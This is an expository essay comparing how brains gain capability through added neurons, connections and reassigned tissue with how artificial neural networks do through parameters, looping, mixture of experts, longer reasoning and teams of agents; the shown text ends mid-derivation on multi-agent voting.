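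Kliemann's team also compared the remaining hemisphere with single hemispheres from people with intact brains. Regions within each of seven functional networks coordinated about as closely as usual, but the links between networks were stronger. In four of the six adults, the strength of these links exceeded the 95th percentile of a comparison group of 1,482 people, and four also had unusually high global efficiency.

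Other evidence counts against the idea that closer integration made up for the lost tissue. The two adults with the most unusual links between networks had the lowest scores for visual and spatial reasoning (72 and 74), and Kliemann and colleagues tentatively suggest that people recover better when their connectivity stays more typical. A later study, *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere*, examined people whose surgeons had disconnected the diseased hemisphere but left it in the skull. Links between networks were stronger in the disconnected hemisphere, which can no longer contribute to normal thinking, than in the working one.

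Stronger links between networks do not require childhood plasticity either. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found them in a middle-aged man who had lost the use of most of one hemisphere to a stroke six years earlier. The stronger links may simply result from losing the use of a hemisphere. The efficiency comparison has a further problem, because it ignores the connections between the two halves of intact brains.

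### The illness behind the operation

Kliemann's team deliberately studied high-functioning adults, and the usual outcome is much worse. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) covers nearly everyone who had the operation at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. About five years after surgery, the patients' average IQ was about 60, and scores depended heavily on the illness that had led to the operation.

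| Cause of the epilepsy | Patients | Average age at first seizure | Average IQ after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome, an inflammation of one hemisphere | 37 | 6.0 years | 73 |
| Cortex that formed abnormally before birth | 27 | 0.7 years | 37 |
| Strokes or malformed blood vessels | 7 | 2.4 years | 78 |

All three groups lost about the same amount of cortex, so the amount lost cannot explain a difference of 36 points or more between the second group and the others. A disorder that disrupts brain development before birth may also affect the hemisphere that surgeons leave in place. In *Two-year outcomes following modified transsylvian peri-insular hemispherotomy*, ten of 32 patients had visible abnormalities on both sides of the brain. Early seizures could also impair the healthier side's development.

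The operation itself often had little effect on IQ. Of 53 patients tested before and after surgery, 34 had IQ changes of less than 15 points, 11 declined by more and eight improved by more. The diseased hemisphere had probably stopped contributing much before surgery, so these results do not show what would happen if someone lost half of a healthy brain.

Some children even benefit from losing brain tissue. *Cognitive performance in distinct groups of children undergoing epilepsy surgery* reports that children whose disease affected a whole hemisphere had the lowest scores before surgery but the greatest potential for improvement afterwards. A hemisphere that spreads seizures to the other can be worse than a missing one, so more tissue helps only if the signals it sends are useful.

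Rasmussen syndrome comes closest to a fair test, because it usually strikes children who had been developing normally. Patients who lost the left hemisphere had an average IQ of 66, compared with 78 for those who lost the right. Their average scores on a vocabulary test were 66 and 89, respectively. The language gap existed before surgery, so the disease had probably caused much of it. Even in childhood, the right hemisphere does not fully replace the left. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* cites a more hopeful series in which all six patients regained a "normal" verbal IQ, but it counts anything above 70, two standard deviations below the mean, as normal.

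Brain-scanning studies tend to miss the patients with the worst outcomes. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* (Bisten, Grün and colleagues, 2025) required two hours of scans and two days of tests, and nine of the 34 enrolled patients could not complete the scans. Kliemann's six adults therefore show what one hemisphere can do under favourable conditions rather than the typical outcome.

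### Competition for the remaining tissue

If one hemisphere has to do the work of two, its functions may compete for space. Neuropsychologists call this crowding, and it usually impairs visual and spatial ability while sparing language. Bisten's team counted a patient as crowded if verbal IQ exceeded nonverbal IQ by at least ten points. The crowded patients had median verbal and nonverbal IQs of 85.5 and 64.5, and the others had 71.5 and 73.5. The midpoint between the two scores is similar in both groups (75 and 72.5), which would be expected if the patients had about the same total capacity but divided it differently. The comparison included only 22 patients, so this is weak evidence.

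Among patients who had lost the left hemisphere, those with crowding had higher fractional anisotropy in the right arcuate fasciculus, a fibre tract important for language. Better connections in this tract may have helped the right hemisphere take over language, but the study doesn't show whether they came before the takeover. The patients also had higher values than healthy people despite having below-average IQs, so good fibres in one pathway are clearly not enough for high general ability.

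Face and word recognition offer a narrower test, because in most adults the right hemisphere is more important for faces and the left for words. The National Eye Institute's *Word and face recognition can be adequately supported with half a brain* (2022) describes an experiment by Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues with people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. They correctly judged whether two faces or two words differed more than 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Which hemisphere they had lost made no detectable difference, so either one can learn both skills.

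But people with two hemispheres did better on both tasks. The shortfall could come from crowding, or from the epilepsy and its treatment. Studies of smaller operations help a little to decide between these explanations. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* studied people who had lost part of the visual system on one side in childhood. They had trouble recognizing faces and objects, but not words. Faces and objects normally engage both hemispheres, whereas words depend mostly on one. If illness had lowered performance in general, word recognition should have suffered too. For some abilities, having the relevant tissue in both hemispheres seems to improve performance, which supports recruitment.

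### Damage to hubs

Studies of adults with brain lesions can test whether some parts of the network matter more than others. In 2021 Justin Reber and colleagues studied two groups of patients with localised brain damage, one of 402 people and one of 102. They measured how important the damaged area was to the network in two ways. For white matter they used edge density, the number of the brain's connections that pass through a given spot. For grey matter they used the participation coefficient, which treats regions linked to many networks as hubs.

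Damage to white matter with high edge density was associated with broad cognitive impairment in both groups. Damage to grey matter hubs was more weakly and less consistently associated with impairment, and six other measures of grey matter hubs were little better related to it. A 2014 study by David Warren and colleagues had suggested that such hubs were more important. It found severe, widespread deficits in 19 patients with damage to regions that link several networks, and narrower deficits in 11 with damage to regions that merely have many links. Reber's result deserves more weight because the samples are much larger.

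A small injury where many fibres cross can therefore do more harm than the loss of a well-connected patch of cortex. This is some of the best causal evidence that thinking depends on integration. But the injury also cuts off healthy regions, which leaves the brain with less usable tissue, so the harm does not come only from lost integration. The evidence does not show that adding fibres to a healthy brain would make it more capable.

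### Visual cortex in people born blind

People blind from birth don't use their visual cortex for sight. In 2003 Amir Amedi and colleagues scanned ten of them while they recalled words, thought of verbs to go with nouns, or read Braille. All three tasks activated the visual cortex, which showed no such activity in sighted people. The blind group also had better verbal memory, and those with more activity in the primary visual cortex remembered more.

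With only ten people, the study probably overestimates the strength of the relation. But there is better evidence that the activity is useful. In 2004 Amedi's team used magnetic pulses to disrupt the back of the visual cortex, and blind people then made more mistakes when they produced verbs, but sighted people did not. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

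This reassignment recruits more cortex and seems to help, but the benefit is narrow for such a large area. In 2022 Karen Arcos and colleagues found that people born blind remembered verbal material better than sighted people, but were no better at remembering sounds without words. Blind people also rely on memory more in daily life, so practice could account for some of their advantage.

### Can cortex take on a new function?

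Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) that the cortex in such cases could already do the relevant processing, and that losing its main input only strengthens this ability or makes it easier to see. They therefore do not think these cases show cortex acquiring a new function.

Part of Makin and Krakauer's argument concerns brain maps, which usually label each patch of cortex by whatever activates it most. Suppose a patch responds to the index finger with a strength of 10 and to the middle finger with a strength of 4. If the index finger is lost, the middle finger will appear on the map to have taken over the patch, even if the response to it is still 4. Makin and Krakauer accept that such weak responses can grow with use, but they deny that a circuit can, even early in life, start to perform a kind of computation for which its structure did not already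 equip it.

Two findings support them. In a 2008 study, Lotfi Merabet and colleagues blindfolded sighted adults for five days while they learned Braille. The adults' visual cortex began to respond to touch, then stopped within a day of the blindfold coming off. Five days is too short to grow new long-distance pathways, so the necessary connections must have existed already. In a 2025 study, Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues scanned three people before an arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. The cortical maps of the missing hand and of the lips barely changed.

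In *Normalisation of brain connectivity through compensatory behaviour, despite congenital hand absence*, Hahamy, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2015) studied people born without one hand. Activity in the hand areas of their two hemispheres was less closely matched than in two-handed people, but the match was closer in those who used their shorter arm more for everyday tasks that normally take two hands. The cortex that would have served the missing hand still seems to take part in movement, so this result also fits the idea of existing capacity.

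Language in blind people is harder to explain this way. In 2012 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that the visual cortex responded to language in people blind from birth, but not in people who had lost their sight later. If blindness only revealed a capacity that was already there, late blindness should reveal it too. Makin and Krakauer could reply that the weak connections survive only if a child uses them early. A 2023 study by Anna Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues gives this reply some support. It found that spoken language slightly activates the primary visual cortex even in sighted people.

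The same argument applies to hemispherectomy. In 2020 Olumide Olulade and colleagues found that the right hemisphere is active during language tasks in healthy young children and becomes less active as they grow up. If a child loses the left hemisphere, the right may therefore strengthen a language ability it already had.

The dispute continues, but both sides agree that cortex without its usual input can become useful for something else. If Makin and Krakauer are right, existing wiring limits which new uses a brain can recruit its tissue for.

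### Mice with more neurons

Researchers can add either neurons or connections to a mouse's cortex by using one of two genes found only in humans. ARHGAP11B adds neurons by making certain cells that later produce them divide more often in the developing brain. For *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion* (2021), Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues bred mice that carry this gene.

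According to Mouse Genome Informatics, a research database, embryos of such mice had about 50% more of these dividing cells midway through development. As adults, the mice had a larger neocortex, with more neurons in the upper layers but not in the deep ones. The length and branching of their dendrites and the number of spines were normal. This is unusually close to pure recruitment by number, since the mice had more neurons, each built much like a normal one.

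The improvement appeared in one kind of learning. MPI-CBG's *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter* describes mice living in a cage with water bottles in the corners. The researchers then gave them access to only one corner, which changed every day. Mice with the gene made fewer mistakes in finding the water than ordinary mice, but they were no better at remembering the location of an escape hole in a maze or where they had received a shock.

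The mice were also less anxious, and a calm mouse might adapt better to a change in its surroundings whatever the size of its cortex. To rule this out, researchers could compare them with ordinary mice that are equally calm. The link with cortex size is more plausible because *Human SERPINA3 induces neocortical folding and improves cognitive ability in mice* reports that a second human gene also enlarged the neocortex and added upper-layer neurons, and that mice with this gene performed better too.

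### Mice with more connections

The second gene, SRGAP2C, arose two to three million years ago, before most of the growth in human brain size. It increases the number of synapses that neurons in the upper cortex receive. In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021) traced the sources of the extra connections by infecting single neurons with a modified rabies virus, which spreads backwards to the cells that send those neurons signals.

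In mice with SRGAP2C, each of these neurons received signals from more cells elsewhere in the cortex, including a motor area and the opposite hemisphere. They also received more excitatory connections from nearby layers. Connections from below the cortex and local inhibitory connections did not increase. This is integration in the sense that the same neurons exchange more information, though it also adds material in the form of synapses.

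The connections changed how the cortex responded to touch. When a vibrating bar moved the whiskers, 34% of the recorded neurons became more active, compared with 23% in ordinary mice. The neurons were also quieter between stimuli, so their activity gave a clearer signal of when the bar was moving. In a computer model, stronger connections from one layer to the next were enough to reproduce some of these effects.

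Schmidt and colleagues then trained mice to tell two rough surfaces apart with their whiskers, one with grooves 0.2 millimetres apart and the other 2 millimetres apart. The mice had to lick left for one and right for the other. Within 50 daily sessions, 89% of the 18 SRGAP2C mice reached 75% correct, compared with 60% of the 20 ordinary mice. These groups are small, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if one fewer SRGAP2C mouse had succeeded. The evidence from learning speed is stronger. SRGAP2C mice improved by about 0.57 percentage points per session, and ordinary mice by about 0.39.

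The advantage may not be limited to touch. SRGAP2C mice also took fewer sessions to master an earlier stage of training, in which the reward alternated between left and right and the mice could succeed by remembering the last side. But the textures were present in that stage too and could have helped them, and Schmidt's team did not test the mice on unrelated problems.

Together, the two experiments show that better learning can accompany an increase in either neurons or connections, with little change in the other. They cannot show which helps more, because one used a task with a changing water supply and the other used a task involving whiskers. A direct comparison would test both kinds of mice, and mice with both genes, on the same tasks.

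### From mice to primates

The division between the genes is less clear in primates. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* reports that monkeys with SRGAP2C had more synapses and more flexible hands, but also more neurons in the deep layers of the cortex. Their better hand control could come from the extra synapses or the extra neurons. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* cites an experiment in which ARHGAP11B enlarged the neocortex of marmoset fetuses, but nobody could test their learning at that stage.

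*Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (Pattaro, Ghibaudi and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that large-brained mammals produce fewer new neurons as adults than rodents do. But their neocortex contains many more immature neurons, which form before birth and can remain undeveloped for years. In mice, some neurons of this kind later mature and join working circuits.

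If some cortical neurons also mature late in people, an adult's cortex could recruit them without producing new ones. That would be an exception to the rule that adults can improve only by changing or reassigning the neurons they already use. This is only a possibility for now, because researchers do not know what these neurons contribute to behaviour, and their number falls with age.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

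Selective breeding can test the effect of brain size without adding a foreign gene. In a study published in 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations, the groups differed in relative brain size by about 9%. The fish then had to learn whether a card with two symbols or one with four led to food. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females, but there was no difference between the two groups of males.

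Larger brains had drawbacks. The gut was 20% smaller in large-brained males and 8% smaller in large-brained females, which also had 19% fewer young in their first brood. This fits the idea that brain tissue takes energy from other organs, although selection for brain size could also have favoured genes that affect the gut directly. In a later study by the same group, large-brained guppies also had shorter lives when protected from predators.

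Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected in 2013 that success on the counting task was weak evidence of better cognition. Later experiments answered part of this objection. In 2018 Séverine Buechel and colleagues found that large-brained females adapted faster when the rewarded colour changed. In 2020 Annika Boussard and colleagues put 96 guppies through ten successive changes. Larger-brained fish again learned and remembered better, but they were no more likely to discover the general rule that the reward keeps switching.

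A larger brain also helped female guppies survive outside laboratory tanks. In 2015 Kotrschal's team released 4,800 guppies into artificial streams with a predator. Large-brained females survived about 13.5% better than small-brained ones, while brain size made no difference to males' survival.

In 2019 Kristina Marhounová and colleagues counted the cells and found that large-brained females had more neurons, at about the same density. The selection had therefore added neurons, not just enlarged them. Where the tissue is added may also matter. In 2023 Zegni Triki and colleagues tested males from other lines, bred for a larger telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain. They did better on tests of flexibility, self-control and working memory, but not on simple association learning.

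These are the best experiments on whether evolving a larger brain improves learning, and they suggest that it does. But they come largely from one group of collaborators in Stockholm, who tested the same breeding lines repeatedly, so other laboratories still need to breed and test their own. The researchers also did not measure whether the extra neurons came with better connections between brain regions. Signals in a guppy's brain travel only millimetres, so adding neurons may require much less wiring and cause much less delay than it would in a human brain.

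## How do artificial neural networks become more capable?

Artificial networks get better at recalling rare facts mainly by having more parameters, and models of a given size have barely improved at this since 2023. Models of the same size have become much better at reasoning, partly through better training and partly because they now do more computation with the same parameters.

### Storage and computation

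A synapse stores information in its strength and takes part in the computation, because signals pass through it. A brain can reuse a synapse by thinking for longer, but it cannot copy the synapse to work on a second problem at the same time. In an artificial network, processors read the parameters from memory, multiply the incoming signals by them and add up the results. They can repeat this any number of times, and a thousand computers can run copies of the same parameters on a thousand problems at once.

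"Fixed substrate" is therefore ambiguous for an artificial network, because it could mean a fixed number of parameters or a fixed amount of computation. A network can do more computation with the same number of parameters. It can also have more parameters for the same amount of computation, if it uses only some of them at a time.

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. An ordinary model uses every parameter once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with *N* parameters performs about 2*N* operations per token. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer also has to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

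| Change to the model | Stored parameters | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make it larger | More | More |
| Train it on more text | Same | Same |
| Run its layers several times (looping) | Same | More |
| Add groups of parameters and use only a few for each token (mixture of experts) | More | About the same |
| Let it write out more reasoning | Same | More |
| Run many copies | Same, but copied | More |

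Engineers choose a model's size and training before anyone uses it, so these choices are comparable to evolution, childhood and practice. Longer reasoning and extra copies change how a model works on a single problem. Looping involves both timescales, since engineers train a model to loop but can vary the number of loops for each question.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and compute. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Their results favoured using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times as much compute, the best model would be about 5.5 times larger and trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

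In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and came to a different conclusion. They fitted this formula for the loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters (*N*), and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens (*D*). *A*, *B*, α and β are constants estimated from the data. Hoffmann's team put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore cuts the second term to 46% of its size, and multiplying the training text by ten cuts the third to 52%.

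Training on more text doesn't change the second term, so according to the formula, the loss of a fixed-size network approaches *E* + *A*/*N*^α but never falls below it, however long the network trains. The formula describes one way of building and training models, though, and a better method can change the constants.

Hoffmann's team concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. By the formula, Chinchilla's two reducible terms add up to 0.25 (0.08 for size and 0.16 for data), compared with 0.30 for Gopher (0.05 and 0.25). Chinchilla also did better on most tests of ability, despite being a quarter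 of the size, because Gopher had too little training for its size.

Developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, since small models are cheaper to run. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, or 9,000 per parameter. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts math or programming problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This improves reasoning without adding parameters.

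### More capability per parameter

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of how well a model performs for its number of parameters. They trained a series of small reference models and fitted a curve that predicts test scores from size. They then used the curve to calculate other models' effective size, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score.

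capability density = effective size / actual size

A model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open models, the highest density reached so far doubled about every 3.3 months. The version of this analysis published in a journal in 2025 covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (Tsinghua University). At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score would have fallen by a factor of about 170 over those 26 months (2^(26/3.5)).

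That factor is uncertain. The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective sizes of large models depend on a long extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues also note that the rate varies with the choice of tests.

The reference curve also assumes training on 1 trillion tokens. A model trained on 36 trillion will get a higher density even if its design is no better, so part of the increase comes from more training per parameter. This is still a gain for a fixed number of parameters, but it takes a lot of compute. By contrast, when developers removed parameters from a large model, or trained a small one to imitate it, the result usually had a lower density than the original.

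Rare facts do not follow the trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as when a little-known museum opened. A model can't work out such a date by reasoning, so it has to store it. Specifying a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and estimates of a language model's storage capacity range from about 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

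Across 100 open models, recall accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a margin of error from -0.04 to 0.33, so it may not have improved. If recall had followed the densing law, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

Li's study has serious flaws. Two researchers reran it in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the scoring code did not match the paper. Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of the largest closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that publishing the paper was premature. But the flat trend over time held in every reanalysis they tried, including comparisons within the same family of models. For now, it is reasonable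 to believe the trend and ignore the size estimates.

### Running the same layers again

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. An ordinary transformer passes each token through the stack once, while a looped model passes it through the same layers several times.

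Suppose someone asks who taught Anna's instructor. The model has to retrieve the instructor's name, Ben, and then the name of Ben's teacher. If it retrieves "Ben" in layer 15 but the fact about Ben's teacher is stored in layer 8, an ordinary model has already passed the layer it needs. It must either have a second copy of the fact in a later layer or write out "Ben" and start another pass. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can use layer 8 on its next loop.

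Zhu and colleagues built two looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four loops, they performed about as well on many tests as ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Test (score in %) | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
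| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

Ouro's advantage is largest in mathematics, and it scores lower on MMLU, which requires more factual knowledge, as we would expect if loops help with reasoning but not with storing knowledge. However, Ouro and Qwen3 trained on different data, and the later stages of Ouro's training included a lot of mathematics, so we cannot tell from the table how much the loops contributed.

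Zhu and colleagues tested storage separately. They generated biographies of up to 500,000 imaginary people, each with a birth date, university, employer and two other details, and trained small models on each person's details 1,000 times. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they looped once or four times.

At 2 bits per parameter, Ouro's 1.4 billion parameters can hold 2.8 billion bits of facts, or 350 megabytes, regardless of the number of loops. This figure is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the storage experiment had only 40 million parameters. Compute does increase with the number of loops, from about 2.8 billion operations per token for one pass to about 11.2 billion for four. An ordinary model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, so Ouro with four loops needs less memory than that model but more compute.

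### Loops and reasoning

To test how well models combine what they know, Zhu and colleagues used nested arithmetic problems such as (*a* × *b*) + *c*, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The models had to give the answer without writing down any steps. On problems with 24 operations, a network with two layers got 7.5% right. Looping the same two layers six times raised this to 78%. An ordinary network with 12 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation, got 35%.

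Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, found an even larger difference with Mamba, a type of network that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. On the same kind of problem, four layers looped six times got 99.35% right, while 24 separate layers got 37.45%, although both networks had the same depth and used about the same compute.

The looped network worked better with fewer parameters because looping made the task easier to learn. It had to learn the rule only once, while the ordinary 24-layer network had to learn it separately at each depth. The 24-layer network can do anything the looped one can, since its layers could in principle become six identical copies of the same four, but training did not produce that solution. The advantage of looping should be smaller on tasks that don't repeat the same operation.

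Ordinary text seems to be such a task. Yu and colleagues found that deep networks without loops still predicted text better at equal compute. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference in 116 training runs by adding loops to the formula from 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N*₁ + *r*^φ × *N*₂)^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N*₁ is the number of parameters used once per token, *N*₂ the number in the looped layers and *r* the number of loops. Looping a layer four times would be as good as having four separate layers if φ were 1, and no better than running it once if φ were 0. The estimate of φ was 0.46, so four loops make the looped parameters worth about 1.9 times their number, and eight loops about 2.6 times. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text as well as a model without loops that had 580 million, but took as much computation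 to train as one with a billion.

Whether looping is worthwhile therefore depends on whether compute or the number of parameters is limited. When compute is limited, adding parameters usually improves text prediction more than adding loops. Loops can put more compute to use when the number of parameters is limited, as it might be on a phone. *Parcae* (2026) reports experiments with the number of parameters fixed at 140 million and 370 million. As compute grew, the best results came from increasing both the number of loops and the amount of training text.

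### Do the gains continue?

Adding loops soon stops helping. The smaller Ouro model scored 41% on MMLU with one loop, 60% with two and 67% with three or four, then fell to 64% with eight. The one-loop score exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model was trained to give its best answers after several loops. The decline after four loops may also result from training, since Zhu's team never trained the finished models with more than four. They had started with eight but reduced the number when training became unstable.

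Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, trained separate models with different numbers of loops and still found diminishing returns. They describe a looped model's effective size as

*N* + κ₁*M*(1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/κ₂))

Here *M* is the number of parameters in the looped layers, and κ₁ and κ₂ are constants. The term in brackets is zero with one loop and approaches 1 as loops are added, so looping cannot add more than κ₁*M* effective parameters. If κ₂ were 3, for instance, four loops would give 63% of the possible gain and 16 loops more than 99%.

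The team fitted this curve to models with up to eight loops and used it to predict the loss with 16. Its predictions were typically off by 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a curve in which the gain keeps growing, like the one Schwethelm and colleagues used. This is good evidence of a limit over the range tested, though it doesn't rule out another design getting past that limit.

A neural network might become more capable if all its layers could use a shared store of knowledge. In *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory combined the feed-forward parts of the layers, which are normally separate, into one large memory that the attention layers read from repeatedly. A fact then needs to be stored only once, and late layers can use it as easily as early ones. With 7 billion parameters, this design needed only 62.6% as much training text as an ordinary transformer of the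 same size to reach the same MMLU score.

The team also converted Qwen3.5-35B, an existing model with 35 billion parameters, to the new design. The converted model was nearly four times as fast, mainly because its reasoning was shorter. On one algebra question it used 516 tokens, while the original used 2,364, almost half of them to repeat and check its work. But the converted model had also been trained on another trillion tokens and then with reinforcement learning, either of which could have changed how it reasons. The comparison of models trained from scratch is fairer, though it covers only one model size.

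### Parameters that exist and parameters at work

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router selects a few of them and the rest stay idle. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Chen and colleagues report that this design is now common in the largest models and in some that run on phones.

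Mixture-of-experts models separate two kinds of recruitment that are hard to tell apart in a brain scan. Adding experts is recruitment by number, while using more experts for each token is recruitment by engagement. In Chen's experiments, mixture-of-experts models could outperform ordinary ones that used three times as many parameters per token, so capability doesn't depend only on how many parameters work at once, and experts that are idle for a given token still contribute to it.

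Idle parameters are especially useful for storing facts. In Li's data, the total number of parameters in mixture-of-experts models accounted for 67% of the variation in factual recall, while the number active per token accounted for 41%. This makes sense because any one question requires only a few facts, but which ones can't be predicted in advance.

Experts also make looping more useful. An ordinary looped model uses the same parameters on every pass, but in a looped mixture-of-experts model the router can choose different experts each time, so later passes can use parameters that earlier ones did not. Chen and colleagues found that adding experts raised the limit on how much looping could improve a model. In a test with over a trillion training tokens, a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.3 billion of them active, matched an unlooped one with 2.9 billion parameters, 0.6 billion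 of them active, on reasoning. The two used the same training compute, but the looped model needed more computation for each answer than an unlooped model of its size would.

Here integration and recruitment reinforce each other, because the extra experts give each loop something new to work with and the loops let the model combine the experts' outputs.

### Thinking for longer

A model can also reuse its parameters by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning give the model 1,000 more passes. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason this way, and published charts showing that its scores on a mathematics competition rose steadily as the compute per answer multiplied.

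Written reasoning differs from looping because the text also stores intermediate results. The model can refer back to a result it worked out thousands of tokens earlier, as a person does when working through long multiplication on paper. A looped model carries its intermediate results forward inside the network, so it doesn't have to write them down, but this leaves no record for a human to check.

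Neither method adds new facts to the parameters. The researchers who checked Li's study corrected the scoring and found that reasoning made only a small difference to factual recall in most leading models. The gain for Claude Opus 4.6 was equivalent to having 1.2 times as many parameters, but for Grok-4.20 it was equivalent to 3.9 times as many, so reasoning may sometimes help a model recall a stored fact that it doesn't retrieve at once.

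A model can make several attempts in parallel instead of reasoning for longer. This helps most when something can check the answers. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 will succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Without a checker, the model has to choose among its answers, for example by majority vote. Voting fails if the same wrong answer comes up more often than the right one, which is common because every attempt uses the same parameters.

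### Many copies working together

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. The agents proved that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even if the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents took 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents worked throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens on average, and a single agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years to write them all.

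All the agents ran on the same internal model, so 10,000 of them had no more knowledge in their parameters than one. The extra substrate consisted of processors and the copies of the parameters they used. The agents could also read a stored version of the internet and run programs, which gave them knowledge and tools from outside the network.

The work depended on more than the number of agents. OpenAI replaced the model with a better-trained version during the effort, so the parameters changed too. A smaller group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, and staff passed that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Staff also used another AI tool to collect and share the best ideas from different groups. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof also relies heavily on methods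 developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and the computing cost several million dollars.

OpenAI did not report what a single agent, or 10,000 agents unable to communicate, would have achieved with the same compute. The result shows that a large team can solve a very hard problem, but not that the problem needed a team of that size.

Teams do less well in smaller studies that control for compute. *PACE* (2026) compiles 360 comparisons between teams of agents and single agents that made several attempts. The teams scored about 5 percentage points lower on average and did better in only 24% of comparisons. Half of the comparisons in a related set of 358 came from one study, so the averages depend heavily on what that study tested. Teams did better on tasks that split into independent parts, such as looking up financial information, and worse on planning and programming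 tasks in which each step depends on the last.

One reason is that agents lose information when they pass on their work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) expresses this with a standard result from information theory:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

*Y* is the correct answer, *C* is everything a single agent has read and worked out, and *M* is the message it sends to another agent. *I* measures how much one of these reveals about another. If *M* is based only on *C*, it can't reveal more about *Y* than *C* does. For example, if an agent has found ten clues and mentions eight, the recipient has less to work with than the sender had.

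The inequality assumes that one agent can take in everything and use it well. Real models often overlook details in long documents, and no current model can read 130 billion tokens at once. For a problem that large, dividing the work among several agents may be the only option, even though each message between them leaves something out.

Dividing the work also makes each agent's share of the compute smaller. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes this as a choice between scaling up one agent and scaling out to many. Suppose agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each agent's small advantage over guessing grows with its compute to the power β. If the votes are independent, the strength of the majority's signal also grows with the square root of the number of agents, *n*. With total compute *B*, each agent gets *B*/*n*, so the signal is proportional to

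(*B*/*n*)^β × √*n* = *B*^β × *n*^(1/2 − β)

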